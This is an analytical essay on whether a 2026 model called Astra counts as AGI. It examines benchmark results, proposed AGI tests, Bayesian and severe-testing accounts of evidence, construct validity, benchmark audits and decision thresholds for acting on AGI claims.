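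Investors didn't react to Huang's statement, as Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports. Economists would expect a belief in explosive growth to show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates rise. A textbook formula for this is

r = ρ + γg,

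where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

The lack of a market reaction is evidence about what investors expected, and they could be wrong. They could also have believed that Astra was AGI without expecting explosive growth from it. But investors lose money when they are wrong, which is one advantage a market has over a press briefing.

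### The tests Astra had taken, and those it hadn't

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It began by noting that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra had near-perfect scores on two of the tests that evaluators or OpenAI had run on it directly: ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's adapter, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Its other scores were lower. Even with tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these tests has a score that marks AGI.

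The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. Astra may well be able to repeat GPT-4.5's success in Turing's game, but GPT-4o's score shows that a capable model doesn't necessarily seem human. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the test in 2001, when programmers still wrote most of an AI system's rules by hand. Nobody can explain a large language model's essay from the model's design, so a pass is now at least as much evidence of the designers' ignorance as of the machine's originality.

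The AGI Society says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the tests on its list would be awkward to run. The coffee test requires a robot, and the Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which would normally take longer than a model stays current.

The employment test, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, is a more practical item on the list. It measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This would give a real percentage, based on a standard close to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Someone would have to test machines in hundreds of occupations, including physical ones, and decide how much each should count. The tests of paid work cover a small part of this, and Astra failed about four fifths of the projects in the Remote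 Labor Index. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* observes that OpenAI's case for AGI rested on "a mosaic of specialized benchmarks" more than on its own test of occupational performance.

It was also unclear which system the claim was about. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the AGI Society published its comparison. The Society points out that, whether or not the proof is correct, Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

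### Eight tasks out of ten

The AGI Society also includes a test with a definite pass mark. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society reports that both men regard completing eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that competent people do, at least in their own fields:

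- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases
- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

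On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it seemed to be a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, as he had long urged. He still denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks.

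By December that last statement was harder to defend. OpenAI's models had put the proof of the local smoothing conjecture into Lean within a day. That is very close to the proof task, although the task requires arbitrary proofs from the literature. Astra's record on unfamiliar games suggests that models may soon complete the video-game task too.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write the AGI definition with Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifting the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the claim that he shifted the debate, because the bet came about ten months before the definition. The criticism that the tasks are too hard is better. Only seven are free of prize-level work, so a system that does eight must do at least one that almost no human can. Passing would therefore be very strong evidence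 of AGI, but a system could fail and still be as capable as a well-educated adult, which is the standard in the definition Marcus signed.

### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas has argued for years that AGI has arrived. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already a general-purpose machine, and later computers improved on it.

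The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject or working the way humans do, since no person is perfect or masters everything. We attribute intelligence to other people because of what they say and do across many situations, and Chen and colleagues saw no good reason not to judge machines the same way when they hold conversations, solve hard mathematical problems and write working code.

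The case is strongest when the successes are taken together, because a sceptic can explain away each one separately but will find it harder to explain away all of them. Suppose a system passes ten tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is strong evidence. But if one other cause, such as an enormous amount of training data, could produce all ten passes, the later tests add little and the combined ratio may stay close to 1.5. So this argument, like the capability indices, depends heavily on whether scores rise together because of one general ability or because companies train for everything.

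Critics reply that some missing abilities matter more than others. Bauschard says the public evidence doesn't yet show that Astra can handle the full range of real life as robustly as people do, invent things without a set goal, or outperform people at most paid work. Huxiu cites an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in the first four months. One shop proves little, especially since many new shops lose money under human management and this one opened well before Astra came out.

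Long-term memory is the hardest gap for either side to dismiss. Those who say AGI has arrived can point to Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Nobody would say he had lost his general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which suggests that a system without lasting memory could count as intelligent and still be unable to hold most jobs. Such a system might meet Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI but not the one in OpenAI's charter.

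Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. He thinks notes have worked surprisingly well. Disregarding where memories are stored is reasonable for a definition based on performance, and an employer could check whether a system learns by seeing if it does a job better in its third month than in its first. The models in Epoch AI's repeated board game had shown little such improvement by August.

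Huxiu also argues that people would stop disagreeing if a system had really crossed the threshold, so the dispute shows that none has. Brockman, too, used to expect a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but he says it hasn't turned out that way. Continuing disagreement shows only that no system has yet satisfied everyone, and agreement was never likely while people meant different things by AGI. Systems will meet the easier definitions first, and people who use those definitions will then be correct to say that AGI has arrived, while people who use stricter ones will be correct to deny it.

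### When a declaration had consequences

At the September briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Under the earlier terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's most valuable models. The leaked threshold of $100 billion in profit gave the two companies a more definite criterion than the word "AGI".

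In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models from after AGI. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the companies didn't say in their public summary what standard it would apply. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger.

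The old arrangement gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI too early. It also gave Microsoft a strong reason to demand proof, so OpenAI would have needed evidence that could survive a legal dispute. No one had a similar reason to demand proof of Brockman's declaration. Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. If so, OpenAI might well have welcomed people to the AGI era whether or not Astra was AGI, so the announcement adds almost nothing to the evidence from Astra's test results.

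## What a result must show before it counts as evidence

A high score like Astra's is stronger evidence of general ability if systems without that ability would rarely get it. Suppose someone gives a new model a 20% chance of having general ability, and thinks a model that has it would get a high score on some benchmark with probability 0.9. The model then gets a high score. If special training would produce such a score 60% of the time in models without general ability, the chance that this model has it rises to

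(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

If special training would produce it only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

The score is the same in both cases, so it can't show which figure is right. To decide, we need to know how the developer trained the model and how easily a system can pass the test without the ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites tests of AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

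### Several passes with the same cause

Suppose the model passes five benchmarks, and special training would produce a pass on each one 60% of the time. If the results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 7.6, which would raise a 20% chance to 65%.

But one training programme may produce all five passes. Suppose half of the models without general ability have had training for this family of tests and pass each one 95% of the time, while the other half pass each one 25% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the chance that a model without general ability passes all five is

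0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.39.

A model with general ability has a 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, chance of passing all five tests. The combined ratio is about 1.5, so the five passes raise the chance that the model has general ability to 28%, only one percentage point more than a single pass did. A sixth pass would lower that chance slightly, because in this example specially trained models pass more reliably than generally able ones.

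A different kind of test would help much more. If the special training gives no advantage on it and models without general ability pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model has general ability from 28% to 77%.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) instead counts a result as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. She calls the probability that the test would expose a false claim its severity. In the example, the claim that the model has general ability passes with a severity of 0.4 if special training works 60% of the time, and 0.9 if it works 10%.

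Severity doesn't depend on the initial 20%, so people who disagree about how likely AGI is could still agree on how severe a test was. But Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019) distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. Someone who gave the model only a 1% chance of general ability would still give it only 8% after it passed the test with a severity of 0.9. Severity alone therefore doesn't tell anyone how likely the claim is, which people usually need to know to make a decision.

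Selective reporting reduces severity, just as an undisclosed number of attempts weakens the evidence from a solved mathematical problem. If a company tries a model in 20 settings, each with an independent 10% chance of a high score without general ability, and reports only the best result, the severity falls from 90% to 12%. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo objects that this kind of searching leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. A Bayesian can reply that readers have learned only that the best of 20 results was high, and that the likelihood ratio for this is close to 1. Both sides therefore have reason to make the company disclose how many settings it tried.

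Statisticians can still disagree about the evidence when everyone knows all the results. One evaluator plans to give a model 12 tasks, and it completes nine. Another sets tasks until the model has failed three, and also records nine successes out of 12. A model that succeeds half the time would do at least this well 7.3% of the time under the fixed plan and 3.3% under the open-ended one. On Mayo's approach, the open-ended plan therefore gives better evidence that the model succeeds more than half the time. The likelihood ratio, however, is the same for both plans. Mayo (2025) discusses this dispute with Bayesians, who hold that such error probabilities shouldn't affect how people assess evidence they already have. For AI tests, undisclosed searching is a more serious problem than this dispute.

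A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games severely tested whether Astra could work out how to play unfamiliar games, because random play almost never wins them. They were a much weaker test of whether Astra was AGI, because a system good at such games and little else would also have passed.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns Mayo's idea into a procedure. Researchers start with the hypothesis that an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict, then design a test that an algorithm predicting something else would probably fail. Benchmark designers could similarly build narrow systems for their own test and check that these fail. CompressARC was in effect such a check on ARC-AGI-1, and it solved 20% of the puzzles.

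### Three accounts of validity

Judging a result by its likelihood ratio or severity assumes that people know what "general ability" or "reasoning" means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of such a property.

| Account | A test is valid if | Demand on a reasoning benchmark | Main difficulty |
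|---|---|---|---|
| Nomological network (Cronbach and Meehl) | its scores relate to other scores as a theory predicts | scores rise with working memory but not with emotional intelligence | the theory comes from studies of people |
| Argument-based (Messick, Kane) | evidence supports each step from the score to its interpretation and use | evidence for one stated claim, such as fitness for legal research | it doesn't explain what reasoning is |
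| Causal (Borsboom) | the property exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | something inside the model that is reasoning and produces the scores | nobody has found such a thing |

Thermometers meet Borsboom's standard, since temperature exists and makes mercury expand. Researchers studying the insides of language models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that no benchmark yet measures reasoning in these models. Freiesleben finds this standard too restrictive, because people use words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what a model does, whatever is inside it.

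Freiesleben prefers the nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's web of predicted relations. Researchers would start from an established theory, such as the CHC theory behind Hendrycks and colleagues' score. They would test narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Then they would check across many models whether this score correlates with other scores as the theory predicts. If it doesn't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests before the theory. Desai and colleagues found that "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with each other, which is a mismatch of this kind.

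Borsboom objected that correlations are never enough, however large. Jung and colleagues' study supports this objection. Models' questionnaire scores failed to match their behaviour, but as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, the same scores had several of the correlations that theory predicts, including one of 0.47 between sexism and racism. When people use a score to predict outside results, Freiesleben also asks them to compare it with those results, which would reveal the mismatch.

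Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. A benchmark can therefore be valid for choosing between two models but not for showing that AGI is near. Freiesleben objects that this account leaves reasoning undefined, which matters to people who study reasoning. But this argument-based account seems the most useful for claims about closeness to AGI, because it requires the person making the claim to state exactly what the score is supposed to show. The accounts can also be combined, using a network to give the term its meaning and an argument to link the score to the claim.

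### The theory behind a score

According to Kearns, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that anyone who does this already relies on a theory of what it means to be capable, usually without stating it. A researcher who treats a plain average as a capability, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random.

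Other theories make different assumptions. Under item response theory, which Epoch AI's index resembles, success on hard questions is a sign of greater ability. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a system either has or lacks each of several skills, and a question may require all of them or any one of them. Each question also has a slip probability, the chance of a wrong answer despite having the skills, and a guess probability, the chance of a right answer without them. The example at the start of this section is such a model with one skill, a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of either 0.6 or 0.1.

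Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results from seven open models on eight tasks. Plain averages and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. Two skill-based theories gave different explanations for why the models did badly at recommending films. Under one, the only possible explanation was poor social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed much of the failure to a lack of it. Estimating how far AI is from AGI requires saying what is missing, and in this case the answer depended on which theory was used.

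The assumption that mistakes are random is doubtful for language models, because rephrasing a question can have a systematic effect and most benchmarks use only one phrasing. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what skills the tasks require, what they held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

They also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools for quick comparisons and don't need a theory. They accept this use, but point out that people later cite the same scores as evidence about generality or progress. A developer can check whether yesterday's change helped without a theory of capability, but someone who uses the same score to claim that AGI is near needs one.

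### When a result carries over to a new setting

A claim that artificial general intelligence is close usually rests on a chain of inferences: a model scores well, so it reasons well, so a product built on it can do a job, so it will soon do most jobs. Reynolds argues that such a chain can fail even with good evidence for every link, because what one study shows may not be what the next one starts from. He compares each study with the next on the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period.

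In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own documents. Neither study measures how often the product misses a crucial case. If it misses one on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the memos will still be defective after review.

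Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later study found that two of the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Errors also accumulate across the stages of a single test, as Caban points out. If a benchmark keeps 70% of the valid information when its designers generate tasks, 80% when software simulates the user, and 75% when a judge marks the work, it keeps only 42% overall. Caban offers this calculation as a rule of thumb, and the 42% is illustrative because he couldn't measure the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. In one test, changing the language model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

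Reynolds applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AGI. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds examined before a certain future date are green and the rest are blue. In the same way, a model's passes in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that it has general ability, but also the hypothesis that it can only handle short, self-contained problems in familiar formats. A long task with missing information could help distinguish between the two hypotheses, but more tests of the same kind can't, however many subjects they cover.

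Later models can also differ from the ones researchers studied. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% after models that reason at length arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a score means the same thing for new models as it did for old ones.

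Academic papers also often generalize from a few models to all of AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published claims about what AI can do, found that 52.5% were about AI in general rather than the particular models tested. The audit didn't separate claims based on many leading models from claims based on one weak model, so the figure doesn't show how many were unjustified.

People with a practical decision to make can sometimes avoid the chain. A law firm can test the finished product, including its lawyers' review, on its own past cases. It then learns whether the product is good enough for that work without deciding whether the model has general ability.

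### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark designers meet standards like these. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these, and experts then chose 445 for review. The reviewers answered the same questions about each paper: what its benchmark was meant to measure, and what tasks, scoring and claims it involved.

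They found weaknesses in almost every paper, including contested definitions and missing statistics. Designers also often chose tasks for convenience. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% drew some of their questions from easily obtained data. About a third compared models with people, and a similar share compared the results with a more realistic setting.

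Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- define what the benchmark measures
- measure that and nothing else
- choose tasks that represent the whole subject
- explain the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the mistakes that models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to

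Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Its makers wrote new questions and explained how it differed from earlier tests, but they didn't keep a secret set of questions, and models did significantly worse on similar new ones. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning.

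The audit has limits. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Caban would want at least 0.67 on a similar measure even for exploratory work. The sample also excludes tests that companies release without peer review. Finally, the audit shows how often designers offered evidence that their tests were valid, but a test can be valid even if the paper describing it offers no such evidence.

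### Whether rankings are enough

Benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning despite these faults. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the usual criticisms but thinks benchmarks have been good at one thing, ranking models.

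His best evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly did well on the much larger ImageNet too, and in nearly the same order. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of messy pictures from the web that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The scores did not carry over, even between similar sets of pictures.

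Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less reliable, because companies train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it would defeat the purpose of a test like Chollet's, which is meant to show how well a system handles a task it has not been trained on.

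Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A won but between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

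A reliable ranking would support the claim that one model is better than another at whatever the benchmark measures, but it couldn't show how far either is from AGI. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a correct ranking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the best AI systems did no better than "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped cause a long loss of interest in AI, although statistical methods later produced today's language models.

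### Saying in advance what would count

People on both sides can avoid reinterpreting a result after they see it by recording beforehand what results would change their conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to say what results would have changed theirs. The standard gives full credit only if they also say whether they recorded this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

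Reynolds gives an example of such a rule, in which an imaginary law firm will accept defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. Before seeing the results, the firm decides that a test supports using the product if the defect rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, and counts against it if the rate is above 3% with the same confidence. Any other result is unresolved. With 200 memos, one defect supports using the product, 18 count against it, and two leave the question unresolved. The firm also rejects the product if any untraceable citation survives review. Without the unresolved category, each side in a dispute can claim that an inconclusive result supports it.

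In late 2025, a sceptic in a debate among effective altruists listed six developments that would help to show that their doubts about near-term AGI were mistaken, with a weight out of five for each:

- AI comes up with new and correct ideas in science or other fields by itself (5)
- researchers make significant progress on basic problems such as generalisation, learning from little data and continual learning (5)
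- a company achieves self-driving without a human in the loop (4)
- humanoid robots have profitable and impressive new uses (4)
- businesses that use AI profit enough to justify current investment in it (3)
- a program learns to play the video game StarCraft II well by practice alone, with no more experience than Google DeepMind's earlier program AlphaStar needed (3)

This list is a better basis for argument than most declarations that AGI is near or far. The sceptic wrote it before the results of 2026, and its items are varied enough that one kind of special training couldn't produce them all. But words like "significant" and "impressive" leave room for dispute. One opponent replied that AI had already achieved the first five items "to substantial degrees", and the sceptic objected that this phrase was subjective. When the sceptic asked what would persuade the other side that it was wrong,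 nobody gave a comparable list.

By December 2026 AI had largely met the first item in mathematics, though people chose the problems. Progress on the second was mixed. Astra had learned unfamiliar games, but models had barely improved from one round to the next in Epoch AI's board game. The sceptic can't tell from the weights how much either should change their estimate. They could if, for instance, each point doubled the odds of AGI arriving soon. Fully meeting one five-point item would then multiply the odds by 32, raising a probability of 1% to 24%.

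### What strict standards cost

Another participant in the same debate asked whether a score of 40% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score was then 18%, would be evidence that AI might soon contribute to mathematical research. The sceptic saw little connection, because language models had done well on tests for years without producing original ideas. The other participant replied that, by this reasoning, nothing short of doing a task could be evidence of progress towards it. FrontierMath's designers had written its problems to resemble research, so success on them should be better evidence of research ability than passing the bar exam is of the ability to practise law.

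That participant gave a 60% chance that AI would produce proofs worthy of a mid-ranking journal within six or seven years, but it took less than one. The participant had taken the benchmark seriously and was still too cautious, and anyone who had waited for full proof of its validity would have had no warning. This case shows that strict standards can delay recognition of real progress, though it doesn't show that other benchmarks are good predictors.

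Careful validation also takes time. A system passed 75% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the benchmark's release, and a study of whether the scores predict performance at work could easily take longer. Reynolds suggests repeating only the parts of an evaluation that a new model affects and reusing the rest. This reduces the work, but evidence about the newest model will usually still be incomplete when people have to decide what to do about it.

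How much evidence they need depends on the decision. Let a be the cost of acting as if AGI were near when it isn't, and b the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting is the better bet when the probability that AGI is near exceeds

a / (a + b).

If failing to act would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. A government deciding whether to fund research on safeguards might be in this position. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm as failing to act, the threshold is 90%, which might suit a contract under which an investor loses valuable rights once AGI arrives.

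For simplicity, suppose that AGI is near if and only if the model in this section's first example has general ability. The 20% chance is already enough for the government to act. If special training produces a high score 60% of the time, even a low score would leave the chance at about 6%, so the test can't change the government's decision. If special training works only 10% of the time, a low score would bring the chance down to about 3%, which is low enough to change the decision, so the test is worth running. Neither case should trigger the investor's contract, because a high score raises the chance to 69% at most.

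Caban wants stricter standards where more is at stake, and would raise the required agreement between judges from 0.67 to 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may release a system. More consistent judging helps whatever the result, but what a developer should have to prove depends on which mistake is worse. In a test for dangerous abilities, the worse mistake is usually to miss one, so the developer should have to show that the ability is absent. When a company announces AGI to customers or investors, it should have to show that its system has the claimed abilities.

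These differences affect how high a probability of AGI people should require before they act, but they don't affect the probability itself. If a government acts at 5%, that doesn't show that AGI is near. An investor who waits for 90% still has no reason to deny that a result has raised the probability from 20% to 27%.
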